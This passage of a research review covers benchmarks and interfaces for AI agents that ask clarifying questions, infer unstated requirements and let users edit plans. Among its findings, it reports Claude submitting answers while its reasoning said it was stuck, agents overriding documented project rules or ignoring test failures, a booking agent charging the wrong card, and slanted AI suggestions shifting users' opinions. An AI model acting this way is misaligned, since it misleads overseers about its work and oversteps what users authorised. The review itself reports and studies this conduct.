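Recent tests require agents that write code and use tools to decide whether to ask. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 real software problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had GPT-4o shorten the descriptions so that important details were missing. A second copy of GPT-4o, given the full descriptions, played the user. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Deepseek-v2 and Qwen 3 Coder.

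When the instructions required models to ask questions, they solved up to 74% more problems than they did from the shortened description alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full description, while Llama reached 54%. The Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only for what they couldn't find there. Deepseek often asked about implementation details that a user was unlikely to know.

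Most models were bad at deciding when to ask. The researchers showed them full and shortened descriptions at random and recorded whether they asked a question in the first three turns. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, even when its instructions called questions critical to success. Under the same instructions, Llama asked in 94% of cases with shortened descriptions and 93% with full ones, so whether it asked hardly depended on whether anything was missing. Sonnet 4 did best, asking in 82% of cases with shortened descriptions and 3% with full ones. With a neutral instruction that only allowed questions, it asked in 56% of cases with shortened descriptions.

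A high rate of asking can be misleading, as Llama's result shows. Huang and colleagues use a benchmark that mixes vague and complete instructions, and they measure how often a model asks separately from whether its decision to ask was right. CLEAT asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions. Its judgement accuracy, which also counts whether it went ahead when nothing was missing, was 83.95%, compared with 65.7% for the untrained model. Other methods with similar asking rates differed widely in accuracy.

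Newer models still struggled with gaps that appear only during the work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 tasks, half software changes and half SQL database queries. Each task contains three to five gaps, which the paper calls blockers. For example, a request might mention "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining "quick". The agent can question a simulated human, which returns the missing detail if the question targets a blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

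| Model | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Software, full information | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |

These drops are steep partly because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. An agent with an independent 60% chance of finding each of four blockers would find all four only 13% of the time. But the models also missed many individual blockers. Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of blockers in the database tasks and 35% in the software tasks, while GPT-5.3-Codex resolved 14% and 24%.

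The GPT models mostly failed by reasoning confidently from false beliefs, the kind of overconfidence that undermines the asking rule, and the option to ask barely changed their behaviour. In 45% of Claude's failures that the researchers classed as misalignment with the task, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

Trinh and colleagues score an agent's questions with Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions that address a blocker) and recall (the share of blockers resolved). An agent that resolves four of five blockers with 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each useless one and a final reward for the share of blockers found. Its questions and its success rate both improved. Training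 on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa.

Setting aside the final reward, this reward differs from the asking rule because it favours any question with more than a 25% chance of hitting a blocker, whether the blocker concerns a colour or a payment. This works in a benchmark where every blocker is fatal, but a booking agent would need to give more weight to the payment.

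### What are the answers worth?

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested the effect of missing information by making three incomplete versions of each of 750 short programming problems, with the goal removed, technical requirements removed or a precise term replaced by a vague one. GPT-4o solved 89.0% of the problems with the gaps filled and 8.9% without. The success rate was lowest with vague terms, at 6.7%. The researchers supplied the clarifications, so the 80-point difference shows the gain from perfect answers, and an agent that asks its own questions may gain less.

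They also tested the questions asked by eleven agents: the coding tools Aider and Codex running GPT-5, and the models GPT-5-Coder, o3, o4, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder, Qwen3-Coder and CodeLlama-70B. In conversation, GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing requirements, taking an average of 1.5 turns for each. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64%, taking an average of 2.4 turns for each. GPT-5-Coder tended to group its questions into one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder asked about one detail, waited, and only then identified another it needed.

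*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent and realistic of these tests. Its 100 tasks come from software jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and each original job paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request, questions a simulated client with no limit on the questioning, and then builds the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra delivered software that passed every test in 67% of the tasks, followed by Claude Opus 5 (63%), Claude Fable 5.1 (60%), GPT-5.6 Sol (57%), Qwen-3.8 Max (55%), GLM-5.3 (54%), Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Luna (both 49%) and GLM-5.3 Flash (39%).

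Two of the models also worked without a client and, separately, with the complete requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate was 6% with no client, 49% after asking its own questions and 75% with the complete requirements. GLM-5.3 Flash's rates were 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking therefore recovered between half and two-thirds of the success rate lost to missing information.

The agents could have recovered more of the hidden requirements by continuing to ask questions. When they stopped, the client had fully stated only 34% to 54% of them, depending on the model. The agents also didn't always understand the answers they got. In a separate quiz, they answered incorrectly on 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained, and incompletely on another 2% to 15%.

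### When in a long task to ask

An answer loses value as the agent does more work that depends on it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit:

$$\mathrm{VOI}_d(t) \le \mathrm{VOI}_d(0)\,\big(1 - C_d(t)\big)$$

$\mathrm{VOI}_d(t)$ is the value of learning missing information of type $d$ at time $t$, and $C_d(t)$ is the share of the actions so far that depended on it. If an agent based 30 of its first 40 actions on the wrong goal, learning the correct goal at that point is worth at most a quarter of what it was worth at the start.

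To measure the decline, they took 84 incomplete tasks from three benchmarks and inserted the missing information at fixed points, whether or not the agent would have asked. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on all three benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 on the tool-use tasks only. The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded when the missing information was the goal (what to produce) or the input (which data to use). The timings are percentages of the steps that an agent with full information normally needed.

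| Task and missing item | Never told | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| Tool use, input | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| Code repair, goal | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| Code repair, input | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |

In the tool-use tasks, telling agents the goal helped a lot 10% of the way through and hardly at all by the halfway point. The paper's abstract claims that any clarification after the middle of a task is worse than none, but its own code-repair results contradict this, since agents that got an answer 90% of the way through still did much better than agents that never got one. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. The third benchmark, a set of simulated office tasks, was too hard to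 show a clear pattern.

The researchers also ran 300 office-task sessions in which three of the models could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Judging by the tool-use results, both GPT-5.2 and Claude asked late for questions about missing goals. But Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, so asking more often and slightly earlier didn't lead to more success.

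Asking everything before starting can fail because agents can't ask about gaps they haven't discovered. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the written database request, with no way to inspect the data, the share of blockers it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. *SWE-Clar* lets agents inspect the supplied files before and between their questions, but they can't start building until they have finished asking. When Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash could keep asking while they built, their success rates fell from 49% to 26% and from 39% to 13%, respectively, perhaps because they confused old assumptions with new answers. For these two models, at least, the best time to ask was after inspecting the files and before starting to build.

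### Users who hold every answer

Apart from the study by Li, Tamkin and colleagues, all of these tests used simulated users or inserted the answers directly. GPT-4o played the user in *Ambig-SWE*, Llama 3.3 70B in *HiL-Bench*, and a larger Qwen3 model in the main evaluations by Huang and colleagues. *ClarEval* looked up prepared replies in a script. In *SWE-Clar*, GPT-5.6 Luna played the client and also reviewed the client's replies before the agent saw them. In each case, the benchmark's designers removed or obscured a known detail and gave the simulated user the information needed to restore it.

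This biases both sides of the rule in favor of asking. The value of the answer is close to its maximum, because someone has already checked that the missing detail matters and that a correct answer exists. A real client may not know the answer, be wrong or change their mind. The cost of the question is close to zero, because a simulated user replies at once and never gets annoyed. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real people. Huang and colleagues include a cost for questions in their formula but set it to zero whenever a benchmark doesn't specify one.

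Simulated users can also be less helpful than people. The one in *HiL-Bench* rejects a question that narrowly misses its target, while a colleague would probably work out what the agent meant to ask. The *SWE-Clar* client answers only within the scope of each question, but a real client might volunteer that the software also has to work on phones.

The missing cost of asking matters most for small tasks. If a *SWE-Clar* project is worth at least its $4,000 price when it works and nothing when it fails, Luna's gain of 43 percentage points is worth over $1,700 per job, which would justify several hours of a client's time. For the flight, when the agent is already 98% sure, a €3 question costs more than the €2.40 it saves on average.

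Simulated people may also want different things from real ones. Li, Tamkin and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as invented people with written biographies, and compared the results with those from their human participants. GPT-4 imitated people well on questions about articles and email addresses but not on moral questions.

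## What happens when the person does not know what is missing?

The simulated users in those tests had every answer that mattered, but real people may be unaware of a requirement the task imposes. Suppose the Lisbon conference has moved its opening session to Monday afternoon and the traveller hasn't seen the notice. If the agent asks which flight she wants, she will say Monday evening and miss the session. People may also not have formed a preference yet, as with the seven-hour layover.

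Ram and colleagues would call the layover an indeterminate gap. The moved session fits none of their three kinds of gap well, because those concern what a user wants, and her problem is a fact she doesn't know. The agent has to check the conference website for the session, while for the layover it has to show her something to react to.

### A payment that had already gone through

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies unknown requirements with TiGanEval, a benchmark of software and research tasks from October 2026. In the paper's running example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the owner tells a coding agent, "Add a retry module to pay again." The request logs show that when a payment times out, the charge has usually gone through and only the response was lost, so an agent that does as the owner asks will charge customers twice.

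Liu and colleagues distinguish three sets of requirements. The true requirements are what the project needs in order to work, whether or not anyone has noticed them. Here they include charging each order exactly once. The stated requirements are what the owner asks for, which may reflect a partial or mistaken understanding. The inferred requirements are the agent's estimate, which starts from the instruction and can grow as the agent explores.

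Each true requirement $r_i$ equals 1 if the delivered work $x$ meets it and 0 if not, and the outcome is their product:

$$U(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i(x)$$

A single miss therefore makes the whole outcome zero, which seems fair for a checkout that retries perfectly and bills people twice.

A missing requirement can be discovered in two ways. In the user-mediated route, the agent delivers its work, something visibly goes wrong, and the owner sends a better instruction. In the agent-driven route, the agent reads the payment records before it delivers anything, finds the completed charge, and checks for a completed charge before every retry. Liu and colleagues call an agent outcome-aligned if it meets all the true requirements while its instructions are still incomplete.

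In 56 of 100 sampled records from SWE-chat, a collection of real people's work with coding agents, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. The users sent about 17 messages each on average. Annotators judged that agents could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements these users added later.

Neither figure directly measures what users did not know. The annotators recorded what users left out, and some users probably knew the requirement but did not mention it. The annotators also counted evidence that appeared during the work, such as error messages, so an agent could not have met all of the 52% at the start.

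### What the models missed

TiGanEval removes that ambiguity by giving the agent a simulated owner who has only partial knowledge of the task. The benchmark has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five true requirements that a program checks. The opening instruction covers none of the five in 39% of tasks, one in 50%, and two in the rest. Human reviewers confirmed that an agent could work out every requirement from the code, the records or experiments. GPT-5.6-Terra plays the owner, who answers questions outside that partial knowledge with "I do not know" and tells the agent to look in the project. When a submission fails, the owner describes one bad consequence and the agent can try again, up to four submissions in all.

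The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the larger models met all five requirements.

| Model | Full instruction, one submission | Partial instruction, first submission | Partial instruction, within four submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 68.8 | 4.7 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 60.9 | 3.1 | 23.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0 | 21.9 | 59.4 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3 | 28.1 | 62.5 |
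| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3 | 25.0 | 60.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1 | 10.9 | 31.3 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 82.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 |

On the first submission, each model scored 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with full instructions. Four smaller open models, a Gemma 4 model and three Qwen models with 9 to 35 billion parameters, mostly failed even with full instructions. The drop may be larger or smaller for the best current systems, because the tests included no Claude or Gemini model and newer models exist, including GPT-6 Astra, which did best on *SWE-Clar*.

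The drop also looks steep because, as in *HiL-Bench*, missing one requirement fails the whole task. The eight models met 84% to 94% of individual requirements with the full instruction and 42% to 69% with the partial one.

Part of this depends on how the developer sets up the agent. In the partial runs, the system prompt told the model that the owner's messages were evidence and that the owner might be wrong about causes. In a second set of runs, the prompt told it to do only what the owner explicitly asked. The share of requirements met on the first submission was 16 to 34 points higher with the first prompt. The second prompt is an artificial control, though, since it told agents to leave other unmet requirements alone even if fixing them would improve the project.

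The models also did relatively worse on research tasks. An unstated software requirement tends to cause a visible failure when the agent runs the code. Nothing crashes if the agent gets an unstated research requirement wrong, such as the range of a measurement or the choice of a control group, so it has to find the requirement by reading.

After the owner complained, agents fixed 37% to 59% of the reported problems by the next submission, depending on the model. They resolved at most 18% of the other outstanding requirements before the owner raised them. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the complaints, which describe symptoms. In one task, the owner reports that a program failed to release a network connection after a response ended, but the rule is that it must release the connection whether a response finishes, fails or stops partway. Some agents repair and test only the reported case,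 so their tests miss the remaining errors.

### Evidence in plain view

The researchers audited 100 failed runs across all twelve models and assigned each a main cause. In 25 runs, the agent replaced a documented project rule with its own and kept it through several submissions. In 21, the agent ran a test that printed the violation, but it then changed nothing. In 11, it fixed the reported symptom but not the rule behind it. In 10, it implemented the owner's mistaken theory although the records contradicted it, and in 5 it never ran the test that would have settled the matter. These 72 failures all involve mishandled evidence. In another 4 runs, a repair broke something that had worked. In the last 24, the agent fell into a loop, ran out of room for text or otherwise broke down, and 14 of those runs came from the small models.

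Most failing agents had access to the information, and it was often on the screen. Asking the owner better questions would not have helped, because the owner didn't have the answers.

To make agents investigate before acting, Liu and colleagues tested a plan mode, in which an agent could read files, run experiments and question the owner, but could not edit anything until it had written a plan. They tested it on only three models, and it did not raise the success rate of any of them. GPT-5.6-Luna stayed at 3.1%, Kimi-K3 fell from 21.9% to 17.2%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 25.0% to 21.9%. The two drops amount to three tasks and two tasks respectively, and could be chance. But the share of individual requirements met also fell by more than 11 percentage points for both models. The agents often stopped exploring too early, wrote an incomplete plan and then followed it faithfully. No owner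 reviewed these plans, and a review might not have fixed them, since the owner could not have noticed the absence of a rule they had never heard of.

An agent may stop early because nothing suggests that something is missing. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 had to write the part of a program that sets up a document search engine. Its code ran without errors but failed every test because it broke two unwritten conventions. Elsewhere in the project, the program wraps each search query in a template before converting it to numbers, so the documents need the same template or the two won't match well. The new code also had to register its language model in a shared directory, or other components would silently fall back to a default model. The agent never looked for either convention, and its written reasoning showed no sign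 that it suspected a gap.

The rule for asking can't help an agent that never considers the possibility. More material doesn't solve the problem by itself. The agent passed 19.1% of tasks on this benchmark, and about 23% when the researchers gave it the source code of everything its work depended on. The agent's own summaries of that code added little.

Jiang and colleagues call the missing conventions tacit knowledge. In the sense used here, they are undocumented rather than tacit, because the paper states each in a sentence or two. Their system, also called PRAXIS, has the agent practise by rewriting functions already in the project. It compares the rewrites with the originals and attaches the lessons to the relevant code. When the agent later works on that code, it gets the lessons without asking for them. This raised the share of tasks solved at the first attempt by 16.7% relative to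 the best rival method.

An interface can do something similar for people. Once an agent has found the lost responses in the payment log, it could fix the problem silently or tell the owner, "Most of these payments went through, so I'll check for a charge before retrying." TiGanEval scores the two equally, but an owner who gets the message learns something about the shop and has a chance to object. That chance matters because, although any reasonable owner would accept the benchmark's requirements, real projects also involve judgement calls, such as whether to refund customers who have already paid twice. An agent that treats every instruction as evidence may override a deliberate choice. In Long and Chilton's example, the booking agent that charged the traveller's personal card had also worked out for itself what the task required.

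### When there is nothing to recover yet

No log or website can show how the traveller feels about a layover, and asking her an open question may not help much either. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The draft feels wrong, so they ask for "a unique tone". The model asks what kind, and they don't know. An emotional version feels like too much and a toned-down one feels too distant. They realise only after seeing both that they want an essay that reveals something personal but stays emotionally restrained.

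The usual alternative is candidate generation, in which the system proposes outcomes or criteria with little guidance and the user's reactions shape what comes next. StoryEnsemble, one of the tools in the review by Ram and colleagues, generates invented users, then problems, then solutions, and uses each choice to generate the next stage. Its users partly form their preferences as they choose. By contrast, an instructor using another tool in the review already has a lesson in mind and picks the closest of four versions of a teaching dialogue.

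Kim and colleagues put this process into a formula so that they can train models on it. In simplified notation, $W_t$ is the set of wishes the user is aware of at turn $t$, $N_t$ is the set of more specific wishes they would recognise on seeing them, and $S_t$ is the set of wishes that the model's reply presents or directly asks about. Then

$$W_{t+1} = W_t \cup (N_t \cap S_t)$$

Suppose a simulated user wants a poem with an animal in it. A draft about a dog makes them realise that they want the animal to be a pet, and only then can they discover that they want a cat. Asking "What type of pet?" won't help them discover this, because they can talk only about wishes they have already discovered ($W_t$), but showing them a poem about a cat will. A near miss also helps a little, because people learn from seeing what they don't want.

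The researchers built trees of such wishes from existing stories, articles and drawings. They rewarded a model for each wish it uncovered, minus a small penalty for long replies. Training raised the small model Qwen3-8B's discovery score for creative writing to 45.2, from 39.0 for the best untrained version. Gains elsewhere ranged from none to about 14%. The most successful model offered several options when the user was vague and refined a single draft when they weren't. An untrained Llama model scored lower when told to help users discover their wishes, because it asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. That result is partly due to the simulation's rules, which forbid those users to answer.

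The test with people gives weaker support. Kim and colleagues had 75 participants write a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of the model. With the trained version, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model and 72% for the one with special instructions. With about 25 people per group, the gap between 84% and 80% is roughly one person. Some participants said the trained model "anticipated what I was thinking", while others found its options overwhelming or "a bit standardised".

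### Working towards a hidden task

A model that offers options also has to decide when to stop offering them and start work. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) treats this problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting with incomplete information. The state consists of the true task, the user's current idea of it and the conversation so far, but the model sees only the conversation. At each turn, it sends a message and decides whether to begin the work, which ends the exchange.

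In one of their shopping tasks, the simulated user wants a toy excavator truck for children aged three and over. The user may start with "I need something to keep him busy" and becomes more specific as the model's replies draw out details. After each turn, the researchers ask the model to rank 15 possible tasks, one of them correct, in a separate thread that doesn't affect the conversation. This lets them track how its beliefs change. They count a success if the correct task is ranked first when the model commits.

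The experiment covered 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning switched off or set as low as possible. When users began with their vaguest requests, the models ended up ranking the right task first in 22% of shopping cases, 28% of professional tasks and 32% of command-line tasks. A random pick would be right about 7% of the time. GPT-5.4 committed to an answer after one or two turns in every setting. Longer conversations were not enough either, since the small Qwen3.5-9B talked for six to nine turns and identified the right product only 16% of the time.

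The models' ability to do the shopping task didn't explain the differences. All 14 scored between 81% and 88% when the researchers specified the task in full, yet they varied almost threefold in how close they came to identifying it. Training Qwen3.5-9B on these conversations raised its accuracy from 15% to 24% and had a larger effect on how often it was confidently wrong, which fell from 53% of cases to 19%. The model had low confidence in most of its remaining errors, which gives an agent a reason to continue the conversation.

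In a smaller test with five products, fifty people took the model's role, this time with users who started from a fairly concrete request. They identified the right product 48% of the time, against 37% for the best model and about 25% for the typical one. The lead over the best model could be due to chance. When the models guessed from the people's conversations instead, the typical model's accuracy rose to 49.5%, so the people's advantage came from how they drew out information rather than how they interpreted it.

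Dai and colleagues also replaced the simulated shopper with real people and got similar results, but these participants were describing tasks they had already completed. The researchers acknowledge that they had no way to recreate an unformed wish in a participant.

### Whose idea was it?

In both projects, the designers fix the user's eventual wish before the conversation starts. If that wish is a toy excavator, a model gets no credit for persuading the shopper to want a kite. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the assistant in their simulation can only bring out wishes the user already leans towards, while a real user with no initial direction may form a wish from whatever the assistant offers.

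People may find it hard to tell whether an AI's suggestion helped them recognise a wish they already had or gave them a new one. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) tested an AI system that offers options to people browsing a content feed. One participant "wouldn't have thought to say" that they wanted a surprise, but felt the option was exactly right when they saw it. Participants also reported more sense of control when the AI started the conversation than when they had to start it themselves. Feeling in control doesn't show whether the participant wanted a surprise before seeing the option.

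Ram and colleagues use the term "induced intent" for suggestions that users come to see as their own ideas. They raise it as a risk but didn't measure it. The closest evidence on memory comes from *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), in which 184 people thought of short solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each idea. At each stage, they worked either alone or with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say where each idea and sentence had come from.

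Mixed work confused participants most. When the idea came from the AI and the person wrote the sentence, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower than when the person had done both. If people were right 95% of the time about their own work, for example, their odds would be 19 to 1, and a 95% cut in those odds would leave them right about half the time. Participants also overrated their accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. Some may have credited the AI with their own ideas, and people also mix up their ideas with those of human colleagues. Still, people do the same kind of mixed work in candidate generation, where they pick a machine's suggestion and then develop it by hand.

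Suggestions can also change what people think. Scientific American reports an experiment in which people answered questions on issues such as the death penalty, some with AI autocomplete that the researchers had deliberately slanted to one side. Those who saw the suggestions stated attitudes closer to the AI's side, even if they used none of its text. Three-quarters of them called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, and a warning didn't protect them. The effect could be smaller for someone choosing a flight or a tone for an essay, because the experiment tested opinions on public questions and the slant was intentional.

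The two experiments make induced intent plausible, but neither followed a person from being offered a goal to falsely believing that the goal was theirs. Induced intent may also do little harm. Friends and shop windows shape what people want all the time, and if the traveller enjoys her direct flight, she loses little by forgetting that the agent proposed it. The worry is stronger if the system gains from her choice, for instance because a booking site earns more on certain fares, or if many people choose from the same narrow set of options. Kim and colleagues found that their models' suggestions lacked variety.

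A record of who proposed what would help with the memory problem, but not with the shift in attitudes. Mor Naaman, whose team ran the autocomplete experiment, turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. The traveller could also write down "no long waits" before she sees any flights, but only if she has already thought about layovers.

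## Does showing and editing a plan produce agreement on how the work is done?

After the traveller has chosen a direct flight, she and the agent can still disagree about how to book it. The agent might use a site she distrusts or pay with the wrong card. Many agents now offer a plan mode that lets the user review the plan before the agent acts. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) describes a plan mode for spreadsheets and explains that the review lets users catch a wrong assumption before the agent changes anything. Plan mode didn't help the agents in TiGanEval, but nobody reviewed their plans.

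### From draft to approval

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype, an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. It is built around a plan that both the user and the agent can change. If the traveller's request seems unclear, the agent first asks her a question. It then writes a short list of steps in plain English, such as "compare direct flights on Monday evening". She can edit the steps, type a message asking for changes, or have the agent write a new plan. The agent starts work only after she accepts the plan.

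While it works, the system keeps checking whether it has finished the current step and whether the plan still makes sense. If the Monday flights have sold out, it drafts a new plan and asks her to approve that too. She can also pause it, use its browser herself and then hand back control.

In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, a user asks an agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop, and the agent plans to search Amazon. The user knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger, so they change that step. The request was already clear, and the edit changed only how the agent would carry it out.

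Accepting the plan doesn't authorise every action in it. Developers label each type of action by whether it can be undone. The system scrolls a page without asking, but always asks before uploading a file. For uncertain cases, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask the user for approval.

The researchers tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Running on GPT-4o, the system answered 30.3% correctly by itself. It answered 51.9% correctly when a second copy of GPT-4o played a user who had a human-written plan for each question. The simulated user commented on plans, but it also helped when the agent got stuck and supplied the final answer in the 18% of tasks where the agent had produced none. These answers could account for much of the gain.

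Twelve people also each used the system for an hour, running three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and working out whether a family would save money with annual aquarium passes. All of them worked for a large technology firm and already knew about agents, according to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), so they probably found the system easier than most people would. Seven edited plans before the work began, usually to add a personal preference. Ten tried to change something while the agent was working, with mixed success. One complained that the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Participants pointed out that neither side can foresee every decision, much as Suchman had argued.

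### Reopening the plan

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built Cocoa, a tool inside a document editor that lets researchers move back and forth between planning and doing. When a researcher highlights a question in their notes, the agent proposes several plans. The researcher chooses one, edits it and assigns each step to the agent or to themselves. For instance, the agent might search for papers while the researcher picks the ones to start from. If an edit makes later steps pointless, Cocoa rewrites them.

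The researcher can let the plan run or stop it after each step. They can also correct a step's output, perhaps by deleting irrelevant papers, before the next step uses it. If the results suggest a better question, they can change an earlier step and run the rest again.

Feng and colleagues had 16 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers work on two questions from their own projects, one with Cocoa and one with a chat window running the same GPT-4o agent. Participants rated how easily they could steer each system towards something helpful. The median was 4 out of 5 for Cocoa and 3 for chat, and nobody rated Cocoa lower. Ratings for ease of use and for the usefulness of the results did not differ significantly. With Cocoa, people spent less of the session reading output (34% against 54% for chat) and more of it correcting output or doing steps themselves (15% against 3%).

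Cocoa gave people more control over the work, but they didn't find the results more useful. The chat window had no editable plan, so the study can't separate the effect of seeing a plan from the effects of editing it and rerunning parts of it.

Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed. Most participants gave every step to the agent, some out of curiosity and some because time was short. When seven of them used Cocoa on real projects for a week, they kept more steps for themselves, particularly those that involved judging what was new about an idea. A short lab session may therefore understate how much people care about who does what.

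Plover applies the same idea to agents that operate ordinary programs by looking at the screen and clicking. Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PLOVER*, split the plan $P_t$ at any time $t$ into completed steps $C_t$ and pending steps $U_t$. A correction can change only the pending steps:

$$P_t = (C_t, U_t), \qquad C_{t+1} = C_t$$

Without this rule, an agent that receives a correction may rewrite the whole plan and redo or lose finished work. The rule keeps the record of what happened, but it can't reverse an action. If the agent has bought the wrong ticket, the traveller can add a step to cancel it, but the purchase stays in the history.

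Users can correct Plover by editing a step, typing an instruction or drawing on a screenshot to mark the right button. Plover shows the revised plan beside the current one, and the user decides whether to adopt it. If the agent repeats the same actions while the screen hardly changes, Plover stops it, marks the step as failed and proposes a way to recover.

Venkatesan and colleagues tested Plover on 38 tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had failed in earlier tests. Working alone, Plover completed 12. The lead author then reran the other 26, stepping in about twice per task, and 17 succeeded fully and 6 partially. The researchers call this an upper bound because the person making the repairs had helped build the system. They also didn't rerun the 26 tasks without help. Some might have succeeded on a second attempt alone, since Plover had already completed 12 tasks that an earlier agent had failed.

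In another test, Plover worked on 25 other tasks with no one intervening. The agent could act on 97% of the steps in its plans, but the plans covered only 62% of the phases in a reference solution. The reference was only one way to do each task, so a plan that differed from it wasn't necessarily wrong. Still, a plan made almost entirely of workable steps can leave out part of the job.

### Can people tell a good plan from a bad one?

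He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 people six everyday tasks to complete in a simulation with an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. The assistant's plans were flawed for three tasks (exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair) and correct for the other three (setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan). One group of participants could edit the plan, a second could check and correct each action as the assistant carried it out, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

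Each participant said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted the answer as well judged if the person trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. All four groups scored 50% or 51%, and someone who trusted every original plan would score 50%, because half of them had flaws. Participants judged the correct plans well 75% to 97% of the time, depending on the task and group, and the flawed ones 3% to 27% of the time.

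This measure is harsh because a plan with a small flaw could still work. The assistant paid the credit card correctly in 78% of cases without help, so trusting that plan was often reasonable. The currency plan is better evidence because it never worked unless someone edited it, yet 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it.

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. The table shows the percentage of each group's tasks that came out right.

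| Task | Original plan | No involvement | Checked actions | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| Television repair | Flawed | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Alarms | Correct | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Flights | Correct | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average | | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

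Editing helped with the currency exchange task. The plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it dropped the second. Few people managed to fix this by splitting the step, even though a tutorial had explained the rule. Editing hurt the alarm task most, because the plan was already perfect and people's changes introduced errors. Across all six tasks, editing slightly lowered average plan quality.

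The trip to Japan failed for a different reason. The plan was fine, but while carrying it out the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only people who could check its actions had a chance to catch this. Even with the best plans, the assistant got 235 of 717 tasks wrong. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but users may then look less closely for the ones that remain.

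Editing plans also made the work more mentally demanding, rushed and frustrating, and checking actions took more effort. Both lowered people's confidence without making their trust more accurate. In *SHRIMP* (2026), people who could edit a robot's plan felt more in control but reported a higher load than people who could only view it. The extra load was significant only for the simplest job, cleaning a table, where the robot's plan rarely needed correcting. These results suggest that a system should offer detailed editing when a task is complex or the agent is unsure, and make it less prominent otherwise.

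Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* couldn't change the plan after the assistant had started, so someone who noticed the missing currency transaction halfway through couldn't add it. The paper suggests showing the predicted action beside each step while the user is still editing, which would have revealed the problem before the assistant started.

### Work as a path that can turn back

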